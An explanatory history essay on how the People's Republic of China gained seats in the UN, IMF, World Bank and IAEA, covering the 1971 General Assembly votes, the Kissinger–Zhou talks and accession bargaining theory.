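# China's accession bargains with international institutions designed without it

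## How a state enters an institution that others designed

The victors of the Second World War built many of the institutions through which states still deal with one another. These included the United Nations; the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency; and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty on trade barriers whose work passed to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995. The People's Republic of China was at first outside them all. It took a seat in the UN in 1971, in the IMF in 1980 and in the WTO in 2001, each time after a long argument with existing members. Governments are now designing international bodies for artificial intelligence, and some may begin without China. Their designers will have to decide what a latecomer must accept and what it may change, and China's earlier entries provide many examples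 of both.

China helped found these institutions under an earlier government, the Republic of China (ROC), led by the Nationalist Party. The ROC's finance minister headed the Chinese delegation at Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference that drew up the IMF. *Toward Universal Membership*, a chapter of the IMF's own history, reports that China came away with the third-largest quota. A member's quota is its capital subscription, and it largely determines its number of votes. The ROC was also one of the 23 original signatories of the GATT, as Harris (1997) notes in *The WTO and APEC*. The Nationalists then lost the civil war. Mao Zedong proclaimed the People's Republic of China (PRC) on 1 October 1949, the ROC government moved to Taiwan, and each government claimed to be the only one for all of China.

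Here, "designed without it" means designed without the PRC. Beijing would dispute even that. In *Struggle to restore China's lawful seat in the United Nations*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs points out that the Chinese delegation that signed the UN Charter in June 1945 included a Communist, Dong Biwu.

For two decades the PRC belonged to almost none of the main international organisations. Country Studies' *China's Role in International Organizations*, from the US Library of Congress, attributes this to Beijing's junior position in its alliance with the Soviet Union and to American opposition after China fought in the Korean War. Beijing was also reluctant to join. Harris writes that for much of the period it regarded the Bretton Woods institutions as instruments of capitalist exploitation.

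How Beijing could later enter an institution depended on what the Republic of China (ROC) had done with its seat after 1949. The ROC kept its seats in the UN and the IMF, so China never stopped being a member and Beijing could claim those seats. It had no seat to claim in the GATT, because the ROC had withdrawn in 1950. Beijing used the language of recovery in both situations. China "regained its legal seat" in the IMF, in the words of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and International Monetary Fund (IMF)* (2000), and in July 1986 the government asked to resume its old status in the GATT. By December 1995, that request had become an ordinary application to accede, as the report of the WTO working party on China records. The WTO's *Protocol on the Accession of the People's Republic of China*, which sets the final terms, recalls in its preamble that China was an original party to the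 GATT, but China still joined under the rule for new members.

### Three ways in

A government can enter an institution by taking over a seat that another government holds. Lawyers call this a question of representation, meaning who speaks for a state that is already a member. Because the membership already exists, its terms are not negotiated. The UN dealt with China this way in 1971, when the General Assembly passed resolution 2758. The United Nations' *Article 3*, a legal commentary on the Charter, treats the episode as one about the representation of an original member. The IMF's 1980 decision likewise admitted no new member and ended no membership. The incoming government still takes on the duties of the seat along with its votes, and IMF officials wanted to hear Beijing accept those duties before they would act.

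A state that is not a member has to accede, which means entering under the institution's rule for newcomers, as China did at the WTO. *Article XII* of the agreement that founded the WTO lets a state join "on terms to be agreed" and requires two-thirds of the members to approve them. It gives no guidance on those terms, and neither did the GATT's earlier rule, *Article XXXIII*. Davis (2025) argues in *Who Joins the Club?* that founders often leave entry rules vague on purpose so that they can choose who joins. Her analysis of more than 200 multilateral economic organisations found that, alongside trade ties, alliances with existing members or similar voting in the UN made a state significantly more likely to belong. On her account, allies get in faster and on easier terms, while rivals face extra conditions and delays. This is discouraging for a state in Beijing's position, since it implies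 that technical preparation alone will not determine the outcome.

A state can also follow a group's rules without joining the group. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement among 35 states to restrain exports of missiles and their parts, encourages all countries to apply its guidelines. In 2004, China pledged to do so and applied for membership. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* reports that the members rejected the application, while NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* lists it as under review. Under either account, China is not a member. According to the MTCR, members make all decisions by consensus and exchange information on export licences and on shipments they want to stop. A state that applies the guidelines without joining has no vote in those decisions.

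### What a seat is worth

The terms of entry are a bargaining problem. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) illustrates this kind of problem with the sale of a house. The owner will not sell for less than £50,000 and the buyer will not pay more than £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, so both want a deal and disagree only about how to divide the £20,000 difference.

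Suppose that membership of an institution is worth 100 to a state, in whatever units its leaders care about, and that staying out, its outside option, is worth 60. Joining adds 40, so the state will accept concessions that set it back by at most 40. These concessions include market opening, inspections and anything else it would rather not give. If staying out becomes worth 80, the limit drops to 20.

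Suppose the existing members would lose 10 by admitting the newcomer, through diluted votes or stiffer competition. They would then need concessions worth at least 10 in return. If the state's outside option is worth 60, the two sides can agree on concessions worth anywhere between 10 and 40. If it is worth more than 90, no concessions are acceptable to both sides and the state stays out.

A better alternative lowers the most an entrant will concede, but it does not always lower what the entrant ends up conceding. Suppose the two sides are heading for concessions worth 25, which would leave the entrant with 75. An alternative worth 70 need not change the deal, because everyone can see that the entrant prefers 75 to 70 and would not walk away. If the alternative is worth 80, the threat to leave is believable, and the members have to reduce their demand to 20 or lose the deal. Muthoo calls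 this the outside option principle. It implies that a rival institution gives a state leverage only if it offers more than the deal the state already expects.

The more patient side in a bargain gets more of the gain, and a side that is comfortable during the talks is more patient. In Muthoo's example, a house-owner who enjoys living in her house is in no hurry to sell it. China's trade talks ran for fifteen years, and it kept trading throughout. In 1999, while still outside the WTO, it exported about $195 billion of goods.

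The 100 and the 60 each combine several things. Harris lists political benefits of membership, such as status and legitimacy, and practical ones, such as economic gains, technical knowledge and a part in decisions. Membership also takes away some of the state's freedom over its own policies. Harris notes that outside GATT, China had to manage well over a hundred bilateral trade treaties and undergo a yearly American review of its tariff treatment. This outside option was workable but not very secure.

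Lipscy argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* that an institution's subject matter strongly affects how good the alternatives to it are. Donors of all sizes can give development aid, so a dissatisfied state can turn to other donors. Financial crises favour a single lender with near-universal reach, so a state dissatisfied with that lender usually has few alternatives. Lipscy is writing about members who threaten to leave, but the reasoning also applies to a state deciding whether to join.

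Existing members often act separately, not as the single party assumed so far. Suppose five members can each block entry alone. If each demands concessions worth 6, the entrant gives up 30 in total and still gains from joining. If each demands 10, the total is 50 and the entrant refuses, even though smaller demands would have suited everyone. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime have this kind of veto, since all 35 must agree to admit a new one.

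Schneider and Urpelainen (2012), in *Accession Rules for International Institutions*, add that the entrant may not know how much the reluctant members will demand. With the numbers used above, suppose the total demand is either 10 or 30 and the entrant can make only one offer. If it offers 10, it gains 30 when that is enough and nothing when it is not. If it offers 30, it gains 10 for certain. It should therefore offer 30 unless the chance that 10 will be enough seems better than one in three. If membership is worth 200 instead of 100, it should offer 30 unless it is about 85 per cent sure that 10 will be enough. An eager applicant can therefore end up reforming more than the members would have insisted on. Schneider and Urpelainen offer this as one reason why powerful states accept unanimity rules, even though such rules also let weak states demand favours in return for their consent.

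Still, an applicant does not necessarily have to concede more when there are more members. In *The Role of MFN in WTO Accession*, Bond, Ching and Lai (2003) modelled an applicant that bargains with two existing members one after the other under the most-favoured-nation rule, which obliges a country to extend to all members any trade advantage it gives to one. A tariff cut won by the first member also applies to the second, which then has less to ask for. In the model, the applicant received a larger share of the gains than the existing members and did better than it would have in a joint negotiation.

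That result concerns three countries trading three goods, so it offers a large applicant only limited reassurance. *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?* (2011) argues the opposite for applicants with big markets. Trade talks are normally reciprocal, but an acceding state makes concessions without receiving matching ones. Members' demands then follow the interests of their exporters, who press hardest where they can sell the most. On this argument, China's size, which looks like a source of bargaining power, also gave members a reason to demand more from it.

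### What the two sides can trade

A price of 25 could consist of many different things. In China's case the bargaining has covered at least these:

- Status. Some institutions sort their members into categories with different rights. In the WTO talks China claimed all the special treatment due to a developing country, and some members replied that an economy so large and fast-growing called for a "pragmatic approach", agreement by agreement. Rank can also matter for its own sake, as a sign that others accept a state as a great power.
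- Seats and votes. These are hard to change later, so they are worth fighting over at the start. Voting shares in the IMF, by Lipscy's account, still tend to favour the states that were there at the beginning. Some governments would rather have no seat than a lesser one: Brazil left the League of Nations in 1926 after the other powers refused it a permanent place on the League's Council and offered a "semi-permanent" one.
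- Exemptions from particular rules, either for good or for a transitional period.
- Inspection, meaning what outsiders may look at, when, and at whose request. The missile group has no verification of any kind. A treaty with its own inspectors asks far more of a state with military secrets to keep.
- Timing. China hoped to be a founding member of the WTO in January 1995 and missed the date. The delay had a cost, because the WTO asked for commitments on agriculture, services and intellectual property that went beyond what the GATT had required.
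- Taiwan. The questions here are whether it has a place at all, under what name, and who enters first. When Taiwan applied to the GATT, it did so as a customs territory and not as a state, and the WTO working party on its entry refers to it as "Chinese Taipei". Beijing did not oppose that application as such, Harris reports, but insisted that Taiwan should not get in ahead of China.

Taiwan is the hardest of these issues to compromise on. Two sides can split the difference on a tariff or a transition period. They can sometimes agree on a name that both will tolerate, as they did in trade, where a customs territory can be a member in its own right. But for decades Beijing and Taipei both rejected most proposals under which each would have represented only the territory it controlled. In the United Nations, where members are states, that left two governments claiming one seat.

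## The United Nations seat, 1949–1971

In November 1949, within weeks of taking power, the new government in Beijing asked for China's seat in the United Nations. Zhou Enlai, its premier and foreign minister, cabled the UN's secretary-general, Trygve Lie. According to a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Zhou declared in his telegrams to the UN that the PRC was the sole legal government of the Chinese people, and demanded that the UN expel the Nationalists' delegates and let Beijing's take part in its work. Along with a vote in the General Assembly, which every member has, the seat carried permanent membership of the Security Council. The UN Charter names the Republic of China as one of the Council's five permanent members, each of which can veto its decisions.

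Beijing's terms barely changed over the next twenty-two years, but the balance of votes in the Assembly did.

### Postponement, then the two-thirds rule

The Assembly first voted on China's seat in September 1950. It rejected Soviet and Indian resolutions in Beijing's favour, asked a committee of seven countries to study the question, and left the ROC's delegates in place meanwhile. The Korean War had begun that June, and before the end of the year Chinese troops were fighting a force under UN command. *The inevitable vote* (chinabooksreview) cites the American diplomat James Hyde's recollection that Britain urged Washington to recognise the PRC in exchange for a ceasefire, a proposal Washington refused without hesitation.

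That December the Assembly also adopted the seemingly procedural resolution 396. It recommended that the Assembly be the body to consider disputes over who represents a member, and that the rest of the UN system take its view into account. The rule suited the United States as long as it could win votes in the Assembly. As late as February 1971, when Somalia challenged the ROC delegate's credentials in the Security Council, the American delegate cited resolution 396 to argue that the Council should not decide the question.

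Each year from 1951 to 1960, the United States persuaded the Assembly to postpone any discussion of China's representation. But newly independent states in Asia and Africa were joining the UN, and many of them wanted the discussion. In 1960 the American motion passed by only 42 votes to 34, with 22 abstentions. The next year the Assembly put the question on its agenda, and the United States changed tactics.

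The new method used Article 18 of the Charter, under which the Assembly decides most things by a simple majority but needs two-thirds for "important questions". It worked like this:

1. A group of states, in most years led by Albania, proposed a resolution to seat the PRC and expel the ROC's delegates.
2. The United States and its partners proposed a separate resolution, declaring that any change in China's representation was an important question. They asked the Assembly to vote on theirs first.
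3. The American resolution needed only a simple majority, because it concerned procedure.
4. Once it had passed, the Albanian resolution needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions.

In 1970 the Albanian resolution won by 51 votes to 49 and still failed, because two-thirds of 100 votes is 67.

Whether Article 18 applied was debatable. The article lists the expulsion of a member as an important question, and the Albanian text used the word "expel". *Chinese Representation in the United Nations Pro and Con* (Browne 1971), a compilation for the US Congress, reprints the UN's summary of the 1969 debate on this point. France held that the question was vital to the UN but did not fall under Article 18, since China was already a member and nobody was proposing to admit a new one. Iraq called it a matter of credentials, which the Assembly treats as procedural for any state. Somalia's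 delegate pointed out that his own government had just come to power by revolution and that the UN had seated its representatives without question.

The Somali example was a good one, but it did not address the main difficulty, which was that China's old government had not disappeared, as it would in an ordinary revolution. It still ruled an island of some fourteen million people, and its delegates were sitting in the hall. Britain, which had recognised the PRC, took a middle course that year. Its delegate said there was "no doubt" that the question was important, and voted both for the two-thirds requirement and for seating Beijing.

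Votes like Britain's were what kept the device working, and they were also its weak point. The two-thirds requirement itself rested on a simple majority. Any year in which most of the Assembly no longer wanted it, the requirement would fall, and the Albanian text could then pass by a simple majority too. A U.S. State Department telegram of 1969 has the totals for 1968 and 1969, and later records supply the rest. Each entry in the table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions:

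| Year | Two-thirds requirement | Albanian resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 73–47–5 | 44–58–23 |
| 1969 | 71–48–4 | 48–56–21 |
| 1970 | 66–52–7 | 51–49–25 |
| 1971 | 55–59–15 | 76–35–17 |

In a November 1970 cable, the U.S. mission to the United Nations warned that the vote on the requirement would be tied if seven supporters switched sides or fourteen abstained (U.S. State Department, *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations to the Department of State*, 1970). Five states had voted for the requirement although they already recognised the PRC, and the mission expected Beijing to press them hard. It also thought that the lobbying needed to win the 1970 vote had used up goodwill. A rumour was circulating at the UN that Washington had asked for support that year on the understanding that it would have a new policy the next.

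The cable called Africa the swing continent. African states had split 18 to 18 on the Albanian resolution, with 5 abstentions, but the mission believed that most of them wanted Beijing admitted without Taipei being expelled. If so, a resolution seating both governments might beat the Albanian one.

### The three drafts of 1971

On 15 July 1971 seventeen states asked the General Assembly to take up the "restoration of the lawful rights" of the PRC. The same day, President Richard Nixon announced that he would visit China. The United States could hardly keep arguing that Beijing had no place in the UN. By the end of September the Assembly had three main draft resolutions before it, which the United Nations yearbook for 1971 describes in detail.

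In the 23-power draft, Albania and 22 other states proposed restoring all the PRC's rights, recognising its representatives as China's only legitimate ones, and expelling "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", the ROC's president, from the UN and all related organisations.

The United States and 21 partners proposed narrowing the two-thirds requirement, which had covered any change in China's representation, so that it covered only proposals to deprive the ROC of representation. Beijing could then enter by a simple majority, while removing Taipei would still require two-thirds.

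The accompanying draft, from the United States and 18 others, proposed the arrangement that this rule would protect, known as dual representation. The PRC would have a seat in the Assembly and China's permanent seat on the Security Council, and the ROC would keep a seat in the Assembly. The Council seat was a late addition. In early August, American officials told Australian diplomats that a reference to it could come later "if this was generally desired", according to a cable published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT, *Cablegram to Canberra*, 1971). George H. W. Bush, then the American ambassador to the UN, argued that the Charter was flexible enough for such an arrangement. Ukraine and Byelorussia, both parts of the Soviet Union, had held their own seats since 1945.

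Beijing replied on 20 August, a month before the Assembly met. The foreign ministry rejected "two Chinas", "one China, one Taiwan" and the idea that Taiwan's status was undetermined. It said that if anything of the kind happened in the UN, the PRC would have "absolutely nothing to do with the United Nations".

This was a credible threat to stay out. The PRC had been outside the UN for twenty-two years, and it now had nuclear weapons, recognition from a growing number of governments, and an upcoming visit from the American president. Most members had come to think that the UN could not deal with disarmament or Asian security without it. Beijing was therefore under less pressure to settle than the members were. The statement also meant that delegates could no longer support dual representation as a way of having both governments in the UN, because Beijing had promised not to join on those terms.

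The American plan also needed Taipei's help, and Taipei gave little. State Department officials struggled through July and August to get the ROC to accept it. Secretary of State William Rogers told ROC diplomats that their only chance was for Washington to back representation for both governments and for the ROC at least not to oppose Beijing taking the Security Council seat. In the October debate, the ROC's spokesman still maintained that his government alone represented China and that the communists were merely "in occupation" of the mainland.

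chinabooksreview thinks this was the ROC's real mistake. Open support from Taipei for two seats would have forced Beijing to turn down the place it had sought since 1949, merely because Taiwan was still there. Perhaps so. The 20 August statement suggests that Beijing would have turned it down, and the Assembly would then have had to choose between a China that came on its own terms and no PRC at all. But some wavering governments might have found it easier to blame Beijing for the impasse if the ROC had been seen to compromise.

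The order of voting was also a problem. DFAT's *Cablegram to New York* (1971) records that earlier that August the Australians had asked how the Americans expected to win. Washington acknowledged that it could not get its dual representation text voted on before the Albanian draft. The Assembly would therefore reach dual representation only if the Albanian draft failed, which depended almost entirely on the two-thirds requirement.

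### Kissinger in Beijing

While the Assembly debated, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, was in Beijing preparing for the president's visit. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XVII* shows that the White House had asked others to fight for the ROC's seat but did not expect them to succeed. Nixon and Kissinger told Bush to "fight hard", but Nixon stayed out of it himself, partly because he did not want to appear to be working against Beijing while negotiating with it. On 30 September Kissinger told him that the State Department was probably overcounting its supporters, since foreign diplomats would make their answers sound as good as possible. Two weeks later Nixon said that the time for Taiwan to leave was "next year".

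On 21 October, four days before the vote, Kissinger told Zhou that it would be best for the policies they had discussed if the Albanian resolution did not pass that year. He said a recent poll had found 62 per cent of Americans opposed to expelling Taiwan, and another shock so soon after the July announcement would give opponents of the new China policy a rallying point. If the American position held for one more year, he said, it would be easier to moderate the year after. He offered nothing within the UN in return for the delay.

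Zhou was not much interested. "Our central question of concern is Taiwan," he replied, and he returned to the island's legal status, asking whether the United States still regarded it as undetermined. Kissinger promised that American officials would not describe it that way again, and said that Washington did not challenge the view of all Chinese that there was only one China. Later in the visit the two men drafted similar language for the communiqué that Nixon would sign.

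In the same day's talks, Zhou said that the Albanian draft could not include a clause on Taiwan's status, and that "if it is passed, the status of Taiwan is not yet decided". The Global Taiwan Institute's *Resolution 2758 and the Fallacy of Beijing's UN "One-China Principle"* quotes the remark from the American memorandum. Zhou seems to have meant it as a complaint. The remark helps explain why he treated his conversation with Kissinger as more important than the vote in New York.

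The visit may have moved the last few abstainers, but it did not start the decline in support for the American position. The table of votes shows that position weakening well before July 1971, and the American mission in New York had forecast defeat in November 1970. Rogers feared that the visit might lose the ROC its seat. He insisted that Kissinger not arrive home from Beijing just before the vote, and after several cables Kissinger agreed to wait a day in Alaska. Kissinger himself thought that any damage dated from July. American embassies had instructions to say that the trip had no connection with the UN question, but few governments are likely to have believed this.

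Beijing was also seeking support from individual governments. Zhou told Kissinger that Britain, which wanted to raise its mission in Beijing to a full embassy, had promised to withdraw its consulate from Taiwan and vote for the Albanian resolution. By October Britain was speaking against the two-thirds rule, which it had called plainly correct two years earlier.

### The night of 25 October

Kissinger and Zhou finished their last meeting at 8:10 a.m. on 26 October, when it was still the evening of the 25th in New York and the Assembly was in session.

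The Americans won the first procedural vote by 61 to 53, with 15 abstentions, so the Assembly voted on the two-thirds requirement before the Albanian draft. It rejected the requirement by 59 to 55, again with 15 abstentions. UPI's *Red China gains U.N. position* (1971) named Italy, the Netherlands, Laos and Turkey among the allies that abstained. According to chinabooksreview, Washington had been counting on eight of the abstainers. Their votes would have given it a 63 to 59 win.

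In a last American attempt to keep the ROC in the UN, Bush asked for a separate vote on the clause expelling its delegates, so that members could seat Beijing and strike out the expulsion. Members rejected the request by 61 to 51, with 16 abstentions. Either the consensus for seating Beijing without expelling Taipei, which the American mission had detected a year earlier, was weaker than it looked, or Beijing's August statement had persuaded enough delegates that this arrangement was not possible.

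The ROC's delegation announced that it would take no further part and walked out. The Assembly then adopted the Albanian draft as resolution 2758, by 76 votes to 35 with 17 abstentions. It never voted on dual representation or on the compromises that Tunisia and Saudi Arabia had put forward. Tunisia's proposal would have let the ROC's delegates stay in the Assembly under the name of Formosa, and Saudi Arabia wanted a plebiscite on the island's future.

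The Albanian resolution won 76 of 111 votes in the final tally, two more than a two-thirds majority required. The two-thirds rule could still have mattered, because governments had switched once the outcome was clear. Comparing the yearbook's roll call on the order of voting with the final roll call in the United Nations' *Restoration of the lawful rights of the People's Republic of China* (1971) shows how many. Of the 61 states that had supported the Americans earlier in the evening, 11 voted for the Albanian resolution, among them Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Israel and Mexico, and 15 abstained. The abstainers included Thailand, Colombia, Fiji and Mauritius, all of which had co-sponsored the two-thirds requirement. If the requirement had passed, many of these 26 states would presumably have voted differently, and the Albanian resolution could have fallen short.

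### What Beijing got, and what it paid

Beijing had demanded China's only seat, the permanent place on the Security Council and the removal of the ROC's delegates from the whole UN system, and it got all three. In return it took on only the duties that every member has under the Charter, including paying its share of the budget. The resolution set no conditions or transition period and required no undertaking about Taiwan or anything else.

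The PRC had to concede so little largely because the Assembly treated the matter as a question of representation, which left no terms of entry to negotiate. Opponents of the Albanian draft objected to this treatment. In the United Nations' *General Assembly Twenty-Sixth Session Official Records*, Honduras's delegate asked how the Assembly could restore rights that the PRC had never had as a member. The ROC and its supporters also argued that the draft would in effect expel the ROC. Under Article 6 of the Charter, the Assembly can expel a member only for persistent violations and only on the Security Council's recommendation, which the United States could have vetoed.

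Algeria's delegate answered that the Assembly would be evicting the representatives of "a dissident minority régime", not a member state, because nobody had ever claimed that there were two Chinese states in the UN. This argument prevailed. The ROC could not easily counter it by claiming protection as a separate member, because its own case rested on being the government of all China.

The voting rule also mattered, because once the two-thirds requirement had gone, no single government could block the decision, and so none could demand concessions in return for its consent. Beijing had to wait instead, spending twenty-two years without a vote in the UN or a veto in the Security Council. For the last ten of those years, a majority of the Assembly chose to keep the two-thirds requirement.

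### Into the rest of the UN system

The next day, the secretary-general sent resolution 2758 to the heads of the UN's specialised agencies and reminded them of resolution 396 of 1950, a rule that had been useful to the Americans and now helped Beijing. The governing board of UNESCO, the UN's education and science body, recognised the PRC on 29 October by 25 votes to 2. The International Labour Organisation, which deals with working conditions, followed on 16 November by 36 to 3, after rejecting an American proposal to leave the decision to its next general conference. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the PRC in December.

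The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) was a more awkward case, because the ROC had left in 1951 and had no seat to hand over. The FAO's council at first invited the PRC to apply for membership. The director-general then reported legal advice that Beijing did not need to apply. According to this advice, the withdrawal notice should not count against the PRC, because it had come from a government whose right to represent China was already in dispute. The FAO's conference agreed by 68 votes to none that China could "resume its place". Much the same argument failed at the GATT, so a withdrawal by the ROC did not by itself decide whether Beijing had to apply for membership. The FAO's members wanted China back quickly and had no tariffs to bargain over.

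The PRC's delegates attended the Security Council for the first time on 23 November 1971, and the other members gave speeches welcoming them. The ROC's spokesman had warned the Assembly that Beijing could wreck the organisation, much as it had split the communist world. Beijing had said it would side with the "third world" against both superpowers.

China's conduct was more guarded than either forecast implied. The Council soon took up the war between India and Pakistan, and China sided with Pakistan. It also discussed the dispute privately with the Americans. The U.S. State Department's *Documents on China, 1969–1972* records a meeting in a Manhattan apartment, which the Americans had picked because nobody would notice it. In August 1972 the PRC cast its first veto, to keep out Bangladesh, which had just broken away from Pakistan. After two decades outside the UN, the PRC was now using the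 entry rules against another applicant, and Bangladesh did not get in until 1974.

China held back on many other issues. It did not take part in votes on peacekeeping forces, and until the early 1980s it refused to help pay for them. After 1972 it cast no veto in an open vote until 1997, when it blocked a military observer mission to Guatemala, which had diplomatic relations with Taipei. It did not disrupt the UN or try to rewrite the Charter, and it was most willing to use its powers when Taiwan or a close partner was involved.

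### What the resolution decided about Taiwan

Resolution 2758 does not mention Taiwan. Governments still disagree about whether it settled the island's position anyway.

Beijing argues that the 1971 resolution made the PRC Taiwan's representative throughout the UN system, because it recognised the PRC's representatives as the only legitimate ones of China and Taiwan is part of China. China's foreign ministry describes the outcome as a complete settlement "politically, legally and procedurally", and its spokesmen maintain that the resolution confirmed the one-China principle. The 1971 debate offers this reading some support. The sponsors argued that Taiwan was a Chinese province, the expulsion clause covered every related organisation, and the Assembly had passed up several chances to provide for Taiwan separately. UN officials have at times taken the same position as Beijing. In 2007, Secretary-General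 Ban Ki-moon cited the resolution in refusing Taiwan's request for membership and said that the UN considered Taiwan "for all purposes" an integral part of the PRC.

Taiwan's government and the United States read the resolution more narrowly, as deciding who sits in China's seat but taking no position on sovereignty over the island. Joseph Wu, then Taiwan's foreign minister, argued in 2021 that it does not even authorise the PRC to represent Taiwan in the UN. The Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington research group that argues Taiwan's side, adds that the resolution removed "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", a description that hardly fits the elected governments Taiwan has had since.

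The dispute over the resolution's meaning has intensified in recent years. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2021 stated that the resolution did not address Taiwan's representation. In 2024 the Australian Senate and the European Parliament adopted texts rejecting the claim that the resolution established Beijing's sovereignty over the island. China's foreign ministry restated its interpretation in a position paper in September 2025.

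The narrow reading better describes what the Assembly decided in 1971. The Assembly never voted on the proposals for a separate Taiwanese seat, either because their sponsors withdrew them or because it did not reach them. Several governments, including Argentina and Spain, said in the debate that the Chinese themselves should settle Taiwan's future. Zhou, who had strong reasons to want a broader decision, told Kissinger that this one would leave the island's status open.

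Even on the narrow reading, in which the resolution dealt only with China's seat, Taiwan would have to apply for its own seat as a new state, as Algeria's delegate pointed out at the time. The Security Council must recommend every new member, so the PRC, which has held a veto there since November 1971, could block the application. Taiwan has had more success joining institutions outside the UN system, most notably the WTO.

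## The IMF, the World Bank and the atomic energy agency, 1971–1990

The General Assembly's 1971 vote did not bind the IMF or the World Bank, and both went on recognising the ROC for nearly nine more years. In 1973 and 1976 Beijing demanded that the IMF expel the ROC. In its 1976 cable, Beijing claimed China's "assets, rights, and interests" in the fund but, according to the IMF's history, did not mention obligations. IMF officials wanted Beijing to address those first. If the IMF expelled the ROC and Beijing did not take over at the same moment, China would lose its membership and have to apply again.

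The deadlock ended when the reformers around Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, began to seek the capital and advice that the two institutions offered. The United States had recognised the PRC in January 1979. The IMF's Executive Board seated the PRC on 17 April 1980 with no votes against, and the World Bank followed in May. Bottelier (2006), in *China and the World Bank*, reports that Deng told the Bank's president China could catch up without the Bank, but "quicker and better" with it.

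The IMF was returning part of its gold to members, and the last argument was over China's share. IMF staff and Beijing agreed that Beijing would receive the gold and take over the ROC's debt from an earlier drawing. Days before the decision, the United States proposed that Taipei should get the gold and repay the drawing itself, and the Executive Board narrowly agreed. Beijing received about $137 million instead of $224 million. It protested but took the seat; a threat to give up the IMF and the World Bank over $87 million would not have been credible.

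China's quota had not changed since 1944. Members more than tripled it by the end of 1980, making it the eighth largest, and China could then elect its own Executive Director. They also added a seat to the Executive Board so that no other developing country would lose its place.

In return China took on the ordinary duties of a member, including yearly consultations on its economic policy. The US-China Business Council (1988) noted that China could now release accurate statistics on production and trade, and in some cases had to. The World Bank sent 32 staff to study the economy in late 1980, and in 1983 Beijing allowed unrestricted distribution of their 1,000-page report. China could delay accepting the fund's rules on free currency exchange for trade and other current payments, and according to the IMF's *At a Glance* it accepted them only in December 1996.

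The Bank lent China about $8.6 billion during the 1980s, but votes were harder to get. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), China's share of world output rose from 3.6 per cent in 2000 to 17.7 per cent in 2024, while its voting shares rose much less. Many observers think this gap helped persuade Beijing to set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016. China holds 26.4 per cent of the votes there.

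### Twelve years before Beijing applied

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming. It also runs safeguards, which are accounting and inspection measures to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Twelve states, not including the PRC, drafted its founding treaty, the Statute, in 1956. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the agency's governing board based on its archives, records that Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union wanted to invite Beijing to the conference that would adopt the Statute. The ROC attended instead and became a member of the agency.

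The atomic energy agency's Board of Governors recognised the PRC as China's only representative on 9 December 1971, six weeks after the General Assembly did. Romania and twelve other countries had proposed the resolution. Beijing did not act on it until September 1983, when it applied as a new member.

Beijing's choice to apply to the IAEA probably followed from its position on Taiwan. The seats it claimed in the UN and the IMF dated from before 1949, but the IAEA was founded in 1957, eight years after the PRC. In the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1984), the Chinese delegate, Wang Shu, explained that Taiwan had joined "by usurping China's name after the founding of New China", and that its actions there were null and void. If the ROC's membership was void, Beijing had no seat to inherit and no reason to honour anything Taipei had signed.

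Wang did not explain the delay, so we have to infer the reasons from what had changed. Beijing was wary of joining international bodies through much of the 1970s, and in June 1974 its leaders accepted a report from two ministries that advised against entering the IMF. The IAEA had less to offer than the IMF, since China already had nuclear weapons and had no nuclear power stations that needed foreign parts. China also objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows five states, including China, to keep nuclear weapons while the others renounce them. IAEA inspectors check that those other states comply.

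By 1983 China had more reason to join the atomic energy agency, because it was preparing to build its first nuclear power stations, in the east and the south. Wang told the conference that the country had plenty of coal and hydroelectric power, but that these were too far from the coast, where industry needed electricity. He said China could do most of the work itself but wanted to cooperate with other countries.

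China had also begun to sell nuclear materials abroad. The CIA's *China* (1985), an intelligence assessment of this trade, dates its start to 1981 and gives hard currency as the main motive. Other governments sharply criticised China for not requiring safeguards on these sales. The CIA thought that Beijing joined the IAEA to limit the criticism and to improve its chances of getting American nuclear technology. This is a rival's guess, but it fits the timing, since China and the United States had a draft agreement on nuclear cooperation ready by April 1984.

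### Admission without a negotiation

China's foreign minister applied for IAEA membership in a two-sentence letter, printed in the agency's *Application for Membership of the Agency* (1983). The minister promised that China would abide by the Statute, carry out a member's obligations and respect the principles of the UN Charter. The Board received the letter on 14 September and on 6 October found China "able and willing" to do these things, the test the Statute sets for new members. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, approved the application by acclamation on 11 October.

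The procedure took 27 days. It involved no working party and no list of reforms, and the conference did not send the application to a committee. Only a Romanian proposal to make Chinese a working language of the conference needed further study, because it would cost money.

Members had little reason to hold out for more from China, since admitting it took no markets or money from them and filled an obvious gap in the membership. The American delegate said that the agency would now, for the first time, include every country with a significant nuclear programme. Nigeria's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, expected China to be their ally.

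The Statute also imposes few obligations on members. A member must pay its share of the budget but does not have to accept inspections merely because it has joined. The IAEA inspects where a state has agreed to inspection, for example under the NPT, as a condition of buying a reactor, or in return for the agency's help with a project. Joining therefore did not open any Chinese plant to inspectors. Reporting the vote, The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) remarked that Wang had avoided saying that China would open its reactors.

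Wang set out China's position in a speech of thanks after the vote, when members could no longer make admission conditional on changing it. He said China would accept the Statute and meet its obligations but still considered the NPT discriminatory. He added that China respected the wish of many states to do without nuclear weapons and "neither stood for nor encouraged" their spread.

His careful wording on exports in the speech revealed little about what China would sell, or to whom. He said China would "take account of" the Statute's provisions, including those on safeguards, when it transferred nuclear materials, technology and equipment. This could mean that every foreign buyer would have to accept inspections, or only that Chinese officials would consider the provisions before each sale. The CIA noted in its 1985 assessment that IAEA membership does not commit a state to require safeguards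 on all its exports.

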